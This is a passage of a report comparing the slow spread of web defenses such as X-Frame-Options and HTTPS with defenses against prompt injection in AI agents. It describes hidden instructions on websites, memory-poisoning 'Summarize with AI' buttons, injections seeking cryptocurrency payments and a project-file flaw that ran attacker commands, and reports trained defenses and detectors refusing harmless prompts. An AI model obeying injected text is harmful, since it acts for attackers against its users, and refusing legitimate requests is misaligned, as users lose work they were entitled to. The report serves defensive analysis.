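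Browser makers chose the header because it was unlikely to break anything. O'Callahan, who had turned down Ruderman's report, now thought that a site should ideally have to give permission before another site could frame it, but he saw no way to impose that on the existing web. He considered the header much quicker to analyze and agree on than Zalewski's default, and Maciej Stachowiak, who helped make such decisions for Safari, agreed. At Microsoft, David Ross built a prototype that made users wait five seconds before a click while it showed them which site they were about to click on. Price's team decided this was too great a burden for such a narrow attack.

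Internet Explorer 8's test release of January 26, 2009, included the header, which Microsoft called X-Frame-Options. To protect its order page, the shop sends this line with it:

```
X-Frame-Options: DENY
```

The browser then won't show the page in any frame. It displays an error message instead, with a link that opens the page in its own window. If the shop sends `SAMEORIGIN` instead of `DENY`, its other pages can still frame this one.

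Under this rule, the browser only has to detect whether there is a frame, not judge whether it is hostile. This makes the rule similar to the fixed limits on tools that David C recommends for agents.

Safari 4, Opera 10.5 and Chrome 4.1 adopted the header. Firefox came last, with version 3.6.9 in September 2010, although Giorgio Maone, who wrote the Firefox security extension NoScript, had asked for the header in *X-FRAME-OPTIONS header against "UI Redressing" AKA Clickjacking* the day after Microsoft's release. Some Mozilla developers preferred a rule within CSP, which Mozilla was then designing. Microsoft replied that it wanted a fix soon and that CSP was still changing.

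The standards document, *HTTP Header Field X-Frame-Options* (Ross and Gondrom, 2013), usually known as RFC 7034, followed three years later. It described how browsers already handled the header and where they differed. It was only informational, and it stated that a CSP rule would eventually replace the header.

### "Zero impact"

In Computerworld's *Researcher: IE8 clickjacking protection will have no impact* (2009), Hansen predicted that the header would have "zero impact" at first because it relied on websites to act. He compared it to HttpOnly, which he guessed about 0.001% of sites used. He had dismissed the header idea when a Microsoft expert mentioned it in their first conversations, because many sites couldn't work with it. He conceded that it would eventually protect more people, but said in another Computerworld article that this would take "years and years of education".

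| Date | Sites surveyed | Sites sending X-Frame-Options |
|---|---|---|
| October 2009 | 10,000 leading sites | 4 |
| Mid-2010 | 500 leading sites | 3 |
| 2012 | 20,000 leading sites | 972 (4.9%) |
| August 2015 | Top million | 55,042 (about 6%) |
| June 2022 | Top million | 201,170 |
| June 2026 | Top million, of which 819,002 responded | 327,918 (40%) |

Hansen was right about the first few years. In 2012, when all the major browsers supported the header, 4.86% of sites used it, while 11.15% still relied on scripts. But use of the header kept growing for more than a decade. HttpOnly, his example of a failure, also became common eventually.

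The table understates the growth because the 2012 survey checked more pages per site than the later ones. Lekies and colleagues checked each homepage and pages linked from it, and only 265 of the 972 sites they found using the header sent it on the homepage. That is 1.3% of the 20,000 sites surveyed. Helme's crawls, which supply the figures from 2015 on, check only homepages, so the closest comparison is between 1.3% in 2012 and 40% in 2026. These crawls miss sites that send the header only on other pages, so the share of sites that protect their login or payment pages is probably above 40%.

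Site owners had reasons to delay or skip the header. Developers of Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, discussed it days after Microsoft announced it, but the developer who raised it in *Consider sending X-FRAME-OPTIONS* wasn't sure it would become a standard. Bugzilla adopted it for version 4.0, after four browsers supported it. The change was tiny, but the developers first had to work out an exception for attachments, which Bugzilla displays in frames. Other sites, such as corporate portals and advertising services, depend on framing across sites and can't simply ban it. Many small sites have no logins and nothing an attacker could gain from a hijacked click, so 100% adoption was never a sensible goal.

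Some protection also arrived without any work by site owners. On the day of Zalewski's proposal, Collin Jackson suggested a cookie setting that would keep a login cookie from reaching a page inside another site's frame. The user would appear logged out, so a stolen click would do nothing. SameSite cookies later worked this way, and Chrome has treated unmarked cookies like this since 2020. Firefox keeps separate cookies for each site a user visits, which has a similar effect. A commenter on Mozilla's *Ideas for preventing clickjacking* had proposed this separation years earlier. Sites that opt back into the old cookie behavior, often because they need to work in frames, remain exposed.

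### Frame-ancestors

The `SAMEORIGIN` setting of X-Frame-Options had a gap because browsers compared the framed page only with the outermost page in the window and ignored any frames in between. Lekies and colleagues used this against the social network Google+. Google's image search displayed other people's pages in a frame, so they could put their own page there and have it frame Google's homepage, which had a button for sharing content. The browser allowed this because the outermost and innermost pages both belonged to Google. In their survey, 72% of the pages that sent the header used `SAMEORIGIN`.

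The header also couldn't name several trusted sites. Internet Explorer added an `ALLOW-FROM` option, but it accepted only one address and other browsers didn't all support it. A CSP rule called `frame-ancestors` solves both problems:

```
Content-Security-Policy: frame-ancestors 'self' https://partner.example
```

The browser displays the frame only if every page that encloses it is on the list. If a site sends both this rule and the older header, current browsers follow the rule.

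Mozilla had included `frame-ancestors` in CSP by 2010. The standard then left it out, and by 2012 only two of the 20,000 sites in the survey used it. RFC 7034 expected a replacement named `Frame-Options`, but the final standard went back to the name `frame-ancestors`. In June 2026 Helme found `frame-ancestors` on 77,873 sites, or 9.5% of those that responded. Many of them probably send the older `X-Frame-Options` header too. Depending on the overlap, between 40% and 50% of sites use at least one of the two on their homepages.

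### Attacks without a frame

Both defenses control framing, but an attacker can also mislead a user about a click without frames. Zalewski (2011) warned that treating clickjacking as a problem with frames was too narrow, and noted that similar tricks worked on keystrokes. Lekies and colleagues describe an attack published in 2011 that uses a double click. The attacker's page opens the target site in a window hidden behind its own and prompts the user to double-click. The first click brings the hidden window to the front, and the second lands on a button there.

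Attacks of this type returned to public attention in late 2024. In one version, the attacker's page opens a new window with a request to double-click, perhaps to prove that the visitor is human, while the original window loads a real site's page that asks whether an app may access the user's account. The first click closes the new window, and the second hits the "Allow" button underneath. The target page isn't in a frame, so neither X-Frame-Options nor `frame-ancestors` applies. SameSite cookies with the `Lax` setting don't help either, because the browser opens the page as it would after an ordinary click on a link. A site can defend itself by keeping such buttons inactive until the user moves the mouse or presses a key on that page.

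In 2025 researchers applied clickjacking to password managers that run as browser extensions. Such an extension adds a small menu to a web page, offering to fill in saved details. A hostile page can make the menu invisible and place it over something visitors are likely to click, such as the button that dismisses a cookie notice. When a visitor clicks, the extension fills a hidden form with, for example, a stored credit card number. No other website is involved, so no site could send a protective header. But the extension's maker can change how the menu behaves and send the update to every user.

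Mozilla opened its page of broader ideas for preventing clickjacking in 2008 and closed it after ten years without activity. By then, some of the links to test cases no longer worked.

### Dating the milestones

| Milestone | Date for clickjacking | Time since first report |
|---|---|---|
| First report | June 2002, Ruderman's report to Mozilla | None |
| Public naming | September 2008 | 6 years |
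| Fix described | September 25, 2008, Zalewski's header proposal | 6 years |
| Platform support | September 2010 for X-Frame-Options | 8 years |
| Wide protection | Perhaps 2020, through cookie defaults; the header alone was still on only 40% of homepages in June 2026 | About 18 years; more than 24 years |

The third date could be 2002, when Ruderman proposed a browser fix. But nobody built it or tested whether it would stop the attack without breaking sites, so the date of Zalewski's header is a safer choice.

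The last date, 2020, is the least certain, because nobody seems to have measured how many sites both opted out of Chrome's cookie default and lack a framing rule. It also covers only attacks that use a frame.

Browser support for a clickjacking defense came two years after the attack was named, while the browser signal that CSRF defenses now use took more than two decades. Wide protection against clickjacking took about 12 years, even using the favorable date.

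## Standards bodies, vendors and incentives, on the web and in AI

HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, spread much faster than the clickjacking header. Of the million most popular websites, 62,043 redirected visitors to HTTPS in August 2015. By June 2026, 658,038 did, or 80% of the sites that responded to Helme's crawler. Many of those sites never added a header against clickjacking, so careless owners can't fully explain the header's slow uptake.

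### Why HTTPS spread so fast

HTTPS stops other people on a network from reading or changing what passes between a browser and a site. Netscape introduced it in the mid-1990s, and for about 20 years most sites used it only for logins and payments, if at all. Then the numbers jumped, as Helme's crawls show:

| Sites in the top million | August 2015 | March 2020 | June 2022 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
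| Redirect to HTTPS | 62,043 | 528,498 | 589,979 | 658,038 |
| Send HSTS | 11,308 | 132,466 | 188,492 | 252,846 |
| Send a CSP | 1,365 | 51,986 | 79,549 | 170,057 |

Nearly four-fifths of the growth in HTTPS redirects came before March 2020. During those years HTTPS became free, and sites without it began to lose visitors.

A site that uses HTTPS needs a certificate, a file in which an organization that browsers trust confirms who controls the domain name. Most certificates used to cost money, and someone had to order, install and renew each one by hand. In December 2015 a nonprofit called Let's Encrypt began giving them to anyone for free. Software on the web server requests a certificate, Let's Encrypt replies with a random value, and the software publishes that value at an agreed address on the site. Let's Encrypt fetches the value to confirm that the requester controls the domain, then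 issues the certificate. The software repeats this every few months to renew the certificate automatically. Hosting companies could therefore turn on HTTPS for all their customers at once.

Browser makers then started warning visitors. In January 2017 Google's Chrome began showing "Not secure" beside unencrypted pages that asked for a password or a card number, and in July 2018 it extended the label to every unencrypted page. A shop without HTTPS had mostly put its customers at risk, but now it could also lose them. Google could hardly have done this in 2010, when the label would have appeared on almost every site and people would have learned to ignore it. Helme's totals don't distinguish the effect of the warnings from that of free certificates, because both arrived between his 2015 and 2020 crawls.

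The low adoption of HSTS (HTTP Strict Transport Security) suggests that the warnings mattered. This header tells browsers to connect to a site only over an encrypted connection. It costs nothing, and a site that already uses HTTPS can add it with one line. But visitors see no warning when it is missing, and only 31% of the sites that responded send it. Only about a fifth of those use settings strong enough for the list of HTTPS-only sites built into browsers.

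An AI company could try to follow Google's example by refusing to connect its agents to any outside tool that lacks a certain defense. But no test can show that a tool will never return an injected instruction, whereas a browser can determine with certainty whether a connection is encrypted. The company can still check who runs a tool and which permissions the tool requests, so HTTPS is an encouraging precedent for those parts of the problem.

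### Who gets hurt and who has to act

On the web, XSS and CSRF mostly hurt people who could not fix them. When a shop's developers failed to encode text correctly, its customers could lose their accounts. The incentives are partly better with agents. A company that gives an agent access to its own files and email risks its own data, so it has a reason to pay for protection.

People who write add-ons for agents have less reason to care about security. Many agents reach outside tools through servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format that Anthropic published in 2024. Researchers from a security company found weaknesses in 40% of 10,000 such servers, according to Check Point Research's *AI Security Report 2026* (2026). They also examined 221 "skills", add-ons for the open-source agent OpenClaw, and found that 70% requested more credentials than they needed. A skill's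 author loses nothing when the skill leaks a user's password. Check Point sells security products, so it has an interest in reporting weaknesses. The figures also cover weaknesses of every kind, so they measure general carelessness better than exposure to prompt injection.

Website owners are in a stranger position. The owner of a site with stored XSS had at least no wish to keep the attacker's script. With prompt injection, the owner is often the one who wrote it. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, worked out who had placed the injections they found in their scan of 1.2 billion web addresses:

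| Who placed the injection | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 80.6% |
| Outside contributors, for example in job advertisements | 2,124 | 17.6% |
| Users, in comments and other posts | 220 | 1.8% |

Many operators were trying to detect bots or keep AI systems from using their content, which they would probably call self-defense. Others wanted AI systems to recommend them. Check Point Research reports that Microsoft also found 31 companies seeking recommendations through "Summarize with AI" buttons on their pages. Clicking the button also made the visitor's AI assistant store a note that the company was a trusted source.

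A defense that depended on website owners, as CSP does, would need help from some of the people writing the injections. AI companies and agent developers will have to do most of the work without site owners. That should make the work faster, since they don't have to persuade the owners of millions of sites, but it also means that injected text will probably keep appearing.

### Defaults that reach millions of sites

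Cloudflare's network delivers web pages for 361,366 of the 819,002 sites that responded to Helme, or 44%. By default, Cloudflare enables Network Error Logging for its customers, a feature that asks browsers to report failed connections. The header that tells browsers where to send such reports was on about 12,000 sites in 2020 and on 289,021 in 2026. About 97% of those sites send the reports to Cloudflare. One company therefore made nearly all the decisions to adopt the feature, and the totals alone would overstate how many site owners chose it.

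Cloudflare could do this because the feature, unlike a strict CSP, doesn't affect how a page works. Helme also grades sites on their security headers. Despite all these defaults, more than half of the sites that responded got an F.

AI companies have the same kind of influence over their own products, as Anthropic showed when it made auto mode the default. Microsoft may soon have more influence than any AI company. According to Check Point Research, it announced plans in 2026 to build agents into Windows, with a full rollout due late that year. Most people will probably keep whatever permissions those agents have at first.

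Defaults can spread a weakness just as widely. Coding agents automatically read certain files when they open a project, and trust their contents. Check Point's researchers found that a setting hidden in one such file could make Claude Code run an attacker's command before the developer had seen the file. Anthropic fixed that flaw, but Cursor, Windsurf and GitHub Copilot also load and trust project files automatically.

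A few companies make the leading models, and many others build agents on top of them. A model maker can quickly give all its customers a model better trained against injections, but nobody knows how to make that training reliable. The methods engineers understand best, such as a rule that keeps an agent from emailing strangers, usually have to go into the software around the model. The agent's builder writes that software, so these defenses have to be added to thousands of separate products. This weakens the argument that AI companies can protect everyone with central updates.

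A review of 100 agents in commercial use suggests that many builders are far behind. *AI Agents Fail Security Test* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that only 11% of the agents withstood a single hostile document, and that agents that write code or operate a computer were the most exposed. Anthropic's results for its own product were much better, but the attacks were different, so the two aren't closely comparable. Poireault reports that Fogel, the Pillar Security researcher, told his London audience that "most organizations are deploying agents faster than they can govern them".

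People who download an open-weight model and run it themselves are even harder to reach. Many use a program called Ollama, and in 2026 Check Point Research described a flaw that had let anyone obtain prompts and access keys from roughly 300,000 Ollama servers. The flaw wasn't prompt injection, but it gives some idea of how many installations stay vulnerable until their owners update them.

One dominant framework could still spread a defense across agents, as web frameworks did against CSRF, but no company seems to have that position. Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) conclude in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that no layer of the market is concentrated enough for one firm's preferences to define the rules. They meant this as reassurance about competition, but it is less welcome for the spread of a defense, because agents have no equivalent of Cloudflare.

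### How much a defense breaks

Browser makers quickly adopted defenses that broke nothing, such as the clickjacking header, but struggled with those that broke logins, such as the SameSite default. HTTPS was an intermediate case. When an owner moved an old page to HTTPS, the browser might refuse to load scripts that still had unencrypted addresses. Browser makers offered a CSP rule that makes the browser request those addresses over HTTPS, so owners didn't have to edit their pages. Helme found this rule on 55,452 sites.

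Agents have an advantage here because they are new. Few businesses have depended on one for ten years, and builders already expect to retest their products whenever a new model comes out. A company that restricts its agents now will upset fewer customers than one that waits until 2031. Jesse Ruderman made the same argument to Mozilla about frames in 2002, and he was right.

Unlike a shop's move to HTTPS, stopping an AI agent from sending email takes away something customers want, and rival companies may not do the same. Competition has so far mostly favored agents that do more and ask for permission less often. Published comparisons of how well models resist injection, however, give companies a reason to improve security, at least when customers read them.

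### Standards work in late 2026

On the web, the defenses that spread fastest were in use before their standards were finished. Microsoft shipped its clickjacking header more than four years before the IETF, which publishes the internet's technical standards, described it in RFC 7034. Let's Encrypt had been issuing certificates for over three years when the IETF published a standard for its automatic procedure in 2019. Trusted Types spread more slowly, and the other browsers followed Chrome only after long changes to the design. AI companies therefore don't need to wait for a standard, but without one, each company's defense may work differently.

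In the United States, the main public work is at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency that writes technical guidance. In February 2026, NIST launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative covering agents' security, identity and connections with other systems, according to SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026). By the end of October, NIST had published the second post in a blog series on agent identity, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

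On November 9 NIST published a draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin and colleagues, 2026), a catalog of attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce their harm. It builds on an earlier series of NIST reports. The new edition concentrates on attacks against agents and has a separate index for them, according to NIST (2026). The public can comment until December 18. NIST intends the draft to give other standards and future practice guides a common vocabulary, so any requirements will come later.

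A common vocabulary would help. Damianakis and Psounis found that NIST, OWASP and MITRE classify prompt injection attacks differently and agree on little beyond the split between direct and indirect injection. But the lack of a common vocabulary probably isn't what delays protection, since developers had a CSRF fix more than a year before the attack got its present name.

NIST asked for advice before drafting any rules for agents, and it received more than 80 substantial comments in March 2026. Wallsten and Oh Lam of the Technology Policy Institute summarized them. Commenters most often asked NIST to extend its existing security guidance instead of writing a separate set for agents. They broadly agreed that indirect prompt injection is the top threat and that a model's own resistance isn't enough. Some commenters, including Perplexity and CrowdStrike, wanted at least one layer of ordinary,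 predictable software outside the model to enforce limits. Trade associations urged NIST to keep its guidance voluntary, and one representing app developers warned that rules written with giant companies in mind could shut out small ones.

On August 4, 2026, OWASP published its third Top 10 list of risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection again in first place. People downloaded the new edition more than 10,000 times in its first 48 hours, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2026), which also announced an Agent Control Standard. "Excessive agency", which means giving a model more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, rose from sixth place to third, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026). OWASP advises developers to assume that prompt injection will eventually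 succeed, and to limit what the model can then do.

The IETF and the W3C, which develops standards for web pages, have worked on how websites deal with the agents that visit them. In 2025 the IETF set up a working group on how bots can use cryptographic signatures to prove who runs them. The signatures help a site identify an agent, but they don't protect the agent from malicious content on the site. Engineers from Google and Microsoft have proposed WebMCP in a W3C community group, whose drafts aren't official W3C standards. WebMCP would let a site offer agents specific functions, such as adding an item to a shopping cart. Agents would then need to do less reading and clicking on the page, but the functions' descriptions and results would still be text from the site.

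Anthropic gave MCP to a foundation within the Linux Foundation in December 2025, so its rivals now have a say in it. Under the protocol's rules, as Damianakis and Psounis note, software should treat a tool's description of itself as untrusted by default. This is sensible, but a protocol can only define the messages that pass between an agent and a tool, and can't check what the model does after reading them.

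US government agencies have to follow some of NIST's security standards, but most businesses can ignore them, and nobody has to follow OWASP's list. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect voluntary guidance to gain force indirectly. Courts may use NIST's standard to judge whether a company was negligent, government buyers may write it into their contracts, and insurers may use it to decide whom to cover. Wallsten and Oh Lam mainly worry that the company whose design NIST chooses would gain a lasting advantage. But the same process could also get a defense into products whose makers would never have chosen it themselves.

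The payment card industry's rules are a precedent from the web. Since March 2025, they have required many online shops to approve every script on their payment pages, and a shop that refuses can lose the ability to take cards. Legislation is slower. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, as passed in 2024, requires software products to have secure default settings, but most of its requirements don't apply until December 2027, and it largely excludes services that run entirely online.

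### Attacks seen so far

An attack that anyone can carry out may change priorities faster than any standard. In October 2010 the programmer Eric Butler released Firesheep, a Firefox extension that let people take over the accounts of others on the same open Wi-Fi network with a couple of clicks. Security engineers had known about the weakness for years. Three months later, Facebook began to offer HTTPS for its whole site.

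Prompt injection hasn't had such a moment, and measurements from 2026 help explain why. Khodayari and colleagues ran 5,200 trials in which 13 models summarized web pages containing injections the researchers had found on real websites. When the models received a page as plain text, they followed the injected instruction in up to 8% of trials, with the smaller models doing worst. When the input kept more of the page's structure, the rate was between 0.2% and 1.1%. Most of the injections were crude, so we can infer little from these rates about what a skilled attacker could achieve. 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, and the most common told the model to ignore its instructions and return random numbers.

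Google also searched a large archive of public web pages, and reported in April 2026 that malicious injections had increased by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Its researchers found pranks, attempts to influence AI recommendations and a few attempts to steal data or delete files. They found few advanced attacks, even though security researchers had published working methods in 2025. Google thinks such attacks weren't worth the effort, because injections used to be difficult and an AI system that followed one often couldn't carry out the attacker's task reliably. It expects this to change as agents become more capable and attackers use AI to automate their work. The archive leaves out most social media, so attacks may have been more common there.

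Check Point's figures come from prompts that its security products inspect, so they cover traffic that web crawls miss. Between March and May 2026, detections of long malicious inputs rose about fivefold, approaching 1% of the prompts it observed, while detections of short ones stayed about the same. Check Point Research considers the rise consistent with more indirect injection, because instructions hidden in a document or web page arrive as a long input, while prompts typed into a chatbot are usually short.

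That interpretation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Three months is a short period, and the company says that prompts were getting longer because agents were reading more outside material. A detector will flag more documents if agents read more of them, and long documents give it more chances to raise a false alarm. The figures also count attempts rather than successes.

Some attackers want money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency payments. Check Point Research also cites ten confirmed cases of prompt injections on the web aimed at committing fraud, destroying data or stealing access keys, but Check Point does not report how much anyone lost.

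For OWASP's 2026 top ten list of risks, the project behind the list collected records of 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. ReversingLabs (2026), citing the project's founder, Steve Wilson, reports that 6,639 of these had enough detail to classify. Security practitioners voted prompt injection into first place, but it wouldn't have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by these incidents alone.

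OWASP argues that the count is low because "teams fight injection hard", so fewer successful attacks reach a public database. This could be true, but it is hard to disprove, because the count would also be low if experts overrated the threat. A better reason to distrust the count is that vulnerability databases record flaws in particular products, and an agent that obeys a malicious email may have no flaw that anyone would register. According to Wallsten and Oh Lam, Anthropic and Microsoft both told NIST that federal definitions of a security incident don't fit cases where an authorized agent causes harm. Some losses may therefore have happened without anyone labeling them as prompt injection.

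In 2017 OWASP used testing data to drop cross-site request forgery (CSRF) from its list of top web risks. It has now kept prompt injection at the top of its list for AI applications despite the data. Both decisions can be right, because CSRF was an old attack in decline, while prompt injection is new and has a growing number of targets. But the companies that build agents have not yet suffered a large, well-documented loss that might lead them to put security ahead of new features.

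Companies also pay outsiders to find flaws before criminals do. When Google started its AI Vulnerability Reward Program in October 2025, it offered a standard payment of up to $20,000 for the most serious type of attack, one that makes a product change a victim's account or data. Jailbreaks didn't qualify. Since 2024, Google had offered up to $250,000 for the worst flaws in Chrome. The gap gives skilled researchers a good reason to work on browsers instead, though it may only reflect that Chrome flaws are harder to find and worth more to criminals.

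Google doesn't expect its work on prompt injection to end. Gavish (2026), in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, writes that prompt injection isn't the kind of technical problem "you 'solve' and move on" from. A company with that attitude will keep spending on defenses even without a disaster, but is unlikely to delay a product until the problem is gone.

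### Whether AI can speed up the repairs

The slowest stage in the history of XSS and CSRF was changing old applications one at a time, and AI can now do much of that kind of work. Jarred Sumner describes a large example in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026). Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, consisted of about 535,000 lines in a language called Zig. In 11 days, one engineer supervising Claude converted it to Rust, a language whose design rules out many memory errors. Claude Code also largely carried out Willison's replacement of the CSRF tokens in Datasette, which was a much smaller change but closer to web security.

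If every site owner in 2000 had been able to order such a conversion, correct encoding would surely have spread faster. But both of these programs had an expert in charge who wanted the change and could judge the result, and many websites don't. Helme found 9,264 sites whose headers show a version of PHP, a common web programming language, that stopped receiving security updates in 2022. Their owners could have installed a newer version for free, although some would have had to adapt old code. AI makes old code easier to adapt, but it can't help owners who neglect their sites.

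Writing code faster also doesn't show developers what a change will break. Mozilla gave up on the SameSite default because of the sites it broke, not because the code took long to write. An AI system can read the code of one application, but it usually can't see the other companies' systems that rely on that application.

Builders of agents are in a better position than owners of old websites because their products are newer and they often already use AI to write the code. If researchers settle on a safe design, many builders could probably convert their products in weeks. Without one, AI can only help them apply partial defenses sooner.

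Attackers get much the same help with writing code. Check Point Research reports that one developer used an AI programming tool to produce VoidLink, an 88,000-line system for controlling hacked computers, in under a week. The firm's analysts had at first thought a team spent months on it. The administrator of a ransomware group built a management tool in three days with AI, but warned the other members that "you still need to understand what you are doing".

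Attackers have a clear advantage because their code doesn't have to keep anybody's business running. The engineer who converted Bun had to preserve what its users relied on, while VoidLink's author could start from scratch and accept failures. But a working repair can protect every user of a program, which favors defenders where most people use the same few programs. Attackers have the advantage among the many small agents and connectors that nobody maintains.

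The US agency CISA has issued guidance that calls for faster containment of intrusions by attackers who use AI agents (Eddy, *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*, December 3, 2026).

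## Can models be trained or filtered to resist injected instructions?

SQL injection became rare because databases let developers keep a command separate from the data it works on. Language models have no equivalent, so AI companies train their models to ignore injected instructions, and many developers add filters to catch them. In the companies' own tests from late 2026, these methods stopped the great majority of attacks. But researchers who tailored their attacks to each defense have broken most of those they tried.

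### How a parameterized query works

A shop's website might look up a customer's orders by name. A careless developer builds the query by pasting the name into a line of SQL, the language most databases use:

```python
query = "SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = '" + name + "'"
```

The database receives one string and uses the quotation marks to find where the name ends, so an attacker who types a quotation mark into the name field can end the name early. The database then processes the rest of the attacker's text as part of the command, which might retrieve every customer's orders.

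A careful developer sends the command and the name separately:

```python
db.execute("SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer = ?", [name])
```

The question mark is a placeholder for the name. The database first works out the structure of the command, which is to search one table and return the rows where one column equals some value. It then can only compare the name with that column, so a quotation mark in the name is an ordinary character. David C of the National Cyber Security Centre says the database can never interpret the input as an instruction, whatever the input is.

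This guarantee covers only values. A placeholder can't stand for a table name or sort order, so developers who let users choose those still have to check the text themselves. They also have to use placeholders in every query. Common database interfaces offered them in the 1990s, yet SQL injection attacks didn't peak until around 2010.

### One stream of tokens

David C gives the example of a system that scores job applicants' CVs, one of which contains a hidden instruction to approve it. Even if the developer sends each CV in a separate field, the software joins all the fields into one sequence of tokens before the model runs. The model never fixes the structure of the task before it sees the CV.

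David C concludes that today's defenses try to impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that doesn't have one. His argument convincingly explains why nobody can offer a guarantee like the database's. It doesn't rule out a good practical fix, because models learn many distinctions that nobody built into them. People also receive instructions and information through the same senses, and a proofreader who reads "delete this chapter" in a novel doesn't usually delete the chapter. A model might learn to ignore injected instructions so reliably that attackers would give up.

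The attacker's side of the problem shows why this is a lot to ask of training. In the definition that Damianakis and Psounis use, the attacker looks for the text *x* with the best chance of success:

max<sub>*x*</sub> Pr(the model's response to *x* achieves the attacker's goal)

Training makes a model less likely to follow injected instructions that resemble the training examples, and a benchmark reports the average probability that it follows them over a list of attacks. Security depends on the highest probability over all possible texts, because an attacker can search for the text that works best. A model could average 0.1% on a benchmark and still follow the instructions in one particular text almost every time. For SQL injection, parameterized queries keep this maximum at zero. Nobody knows how to calculate it for a large language model, so the best available evidence that a model is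 secure is that skilled people have tried hard to break it and failed.

Defenders may have better prospects than the number of possible texts suggests. Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 attack instructions from 20 public datasets and labeled several thousand of them by how they were built. Attacks usually combined techniques from only a few of six basic mechanisms, such as imitating a more trusted source or giving the model a reason to comply. The researchers hypothesize that if most successful attacks work in one of these ways, training against each mechanism could protect a model from many attacks it has never seen. They also found that common benchmarks don't cover the full range of attacks, and that contestants in a public competition favored the mechanisms these benchmarks test least.

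Engineers can also change the model itself. One design, instructional segment embedding, labels the internal representation of each token to show whether the token came from the developer, the user or an outside document. An attacker can't forge the label by writing text. But the model has to learn from examples how to treat text with each label, so it might still follow instructions in a persuasive document.

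### Marking and ranking text

The simplest defense is to mark the untrusted text. The software puts tags around a web page, and the prompt identifies anything between them as data. Microsoft's version, Spotlighting, can mark the text throughout by inserting a special character between words or encoding the whole passage. Marking causes few refusals, but it lengthens the input, and weaker models may misread encoded text.

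The rankings of authority that AI companies train their models to respect cover many kinds of text. Damianakis and Psounis summarize those that several companies have published:

| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The AI company's fixed rules and safety training |
| Full | The system prompt of the platform |
| High | The developer's prompt and most descriptions of tools |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
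| None | Web pages, files, tool outputs, messages from other agents, text quoted by the user |

The companies' rankings differ in places, and no standard covers them. A company teaches a model its ranking by training the model on conversations with conflicting instructions and rewarding responses that follow the higher-ranked instruction.

The bottom row is hard to apply in ordinary work. A programmer may ask an agent to install a program by following its documentation. The documentation has no authority of its own, but the user's request gives it some. A model that refuses to follow the steps can't do the job, but one that follows every step will also follow a harmful one that an attacker added. The model has to judge how much authority the user meant to give the documentation, and a placeholder can't replace that judgment.

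### Training on good and bad answers

StruQ, a method from researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, is probably the closest imitation of a parameterized query. The prompt has one field for instructions and another for data, with reserved markers between them. The software removes these markers from outside text so that an attacker can't forge them. The researchers then train the model on examples where the data field contains an instruction and the correct response ignores it. Unlike a database, which enforces the separation between fields, the model has only learned to respect it.

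A later method, SecAlign, trains a model on pairs of answers to prompts that contain an injection. One answer does the user's task and the other obeys the attacker. Training makes the first answer more likely relative to the second, so the model learns directly what to avoid. Researchers at Meta and Berkeley applied this method to larger training runs and released the resulting models, called Meta SecAlign, for anyone to download.

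These methods can make a model refuse harmless work. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics*, tested StruQ and SecAlign on two open-weight models, Llama 3 and Mistral. They put two unrelated exam questions into one prompt, neither of them an attack, and recorded how often the model refused each. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the results were:

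| Model | Refused the first question | Refused the second question | Correct on the second question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.5% | 4.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3 with StruQ | 6.0% | 90.0% | 5.0% |
| Llama 3 with SecAlign | 3.5% | 34.0% | 29.5% |
| Mistral | 2.7% | 2.3% | 48.6% |
| Mistral with StruQ | 2.4% | 62.2% | 19.1% |
| Mistral with SecAlign | 1.1% | 89.6% | 3.8% |

Li and colleagues attribute this to the training data, in which attacks tend to come late in the prompt. The models learned to treat any late text as suspect, which is easier than recognizing what an attacker wants. Part of the effect may be intended, since many injections look like an extra task at the end of a prompt. But these prompts contained only the two questions, and a person who asked both would want both answered.

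The defended Llama 3 also wrote shorter answers than the original, which suggests that StruQ had made it less likely to reason at length. It isn't clear how far these results apply to the leading commercial models, which are much larger and get far more varied training. The test does show why a low attack success rate isn't enough, since a model that refused everything would have an attack success rate of zero.

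### Separate detectors

A detector is another model that reads outside text and tries to block injections before the main model sees them. Meta's PromptGuard, for example, is a small classifier trained on attacks and harmless text. Other detectors examine the main model's internal activity for signs that it has drifted from the user's task. Developers like detectors because they can add one to any model and update it separately.

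The weakness is the one that browsers' XSS filters had, which is that an attacker can reword the attack until it passes. Detectors also block harmless text. Li and colleagues gave five of them ordinary prompts, then 113 harmless prompts that contained words common in attacks, and then the same 113 prompts with those words removed. The table gives the share each detector blocked:

| Detector | Ordinary prompts | Prompts with trigger words | Trigger words removed |
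|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard2 | 7.4% | 11.5% | 1.7% |
| LakeraGuard | 9.1% | 58.5% | 47.7% |
| ProtectAIv2 | 13.8% | 53.9% | 23.8% |
| FMOPS | 65.3% | 86.7% | 78.7% |
| Deepset | 65.9% | 87.6% | 86.7% |

Li and colleagues write that a single trigger word can raise false refusals by up to 50 percentage points, roughly LakeraGuard's jump from 9.1% to 58.5%. But when they removed the trigger words, LakeraGuard's rate fell by only about 11 points, so most of the jump must come from other differences between the two sets of prompts. ProtectAIv2's 30-point drop is better evidence that some detectors react to particular words.

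Even the lowest rates are a nuisance. If a person's email resembled the ordinary prompts, an assistant with PromptGuard2 would block about seven of every hundred harmless messages. A company that hears complaints will be tempted to loosen the detector, which would let more attacks through.

### Attackers who adapt

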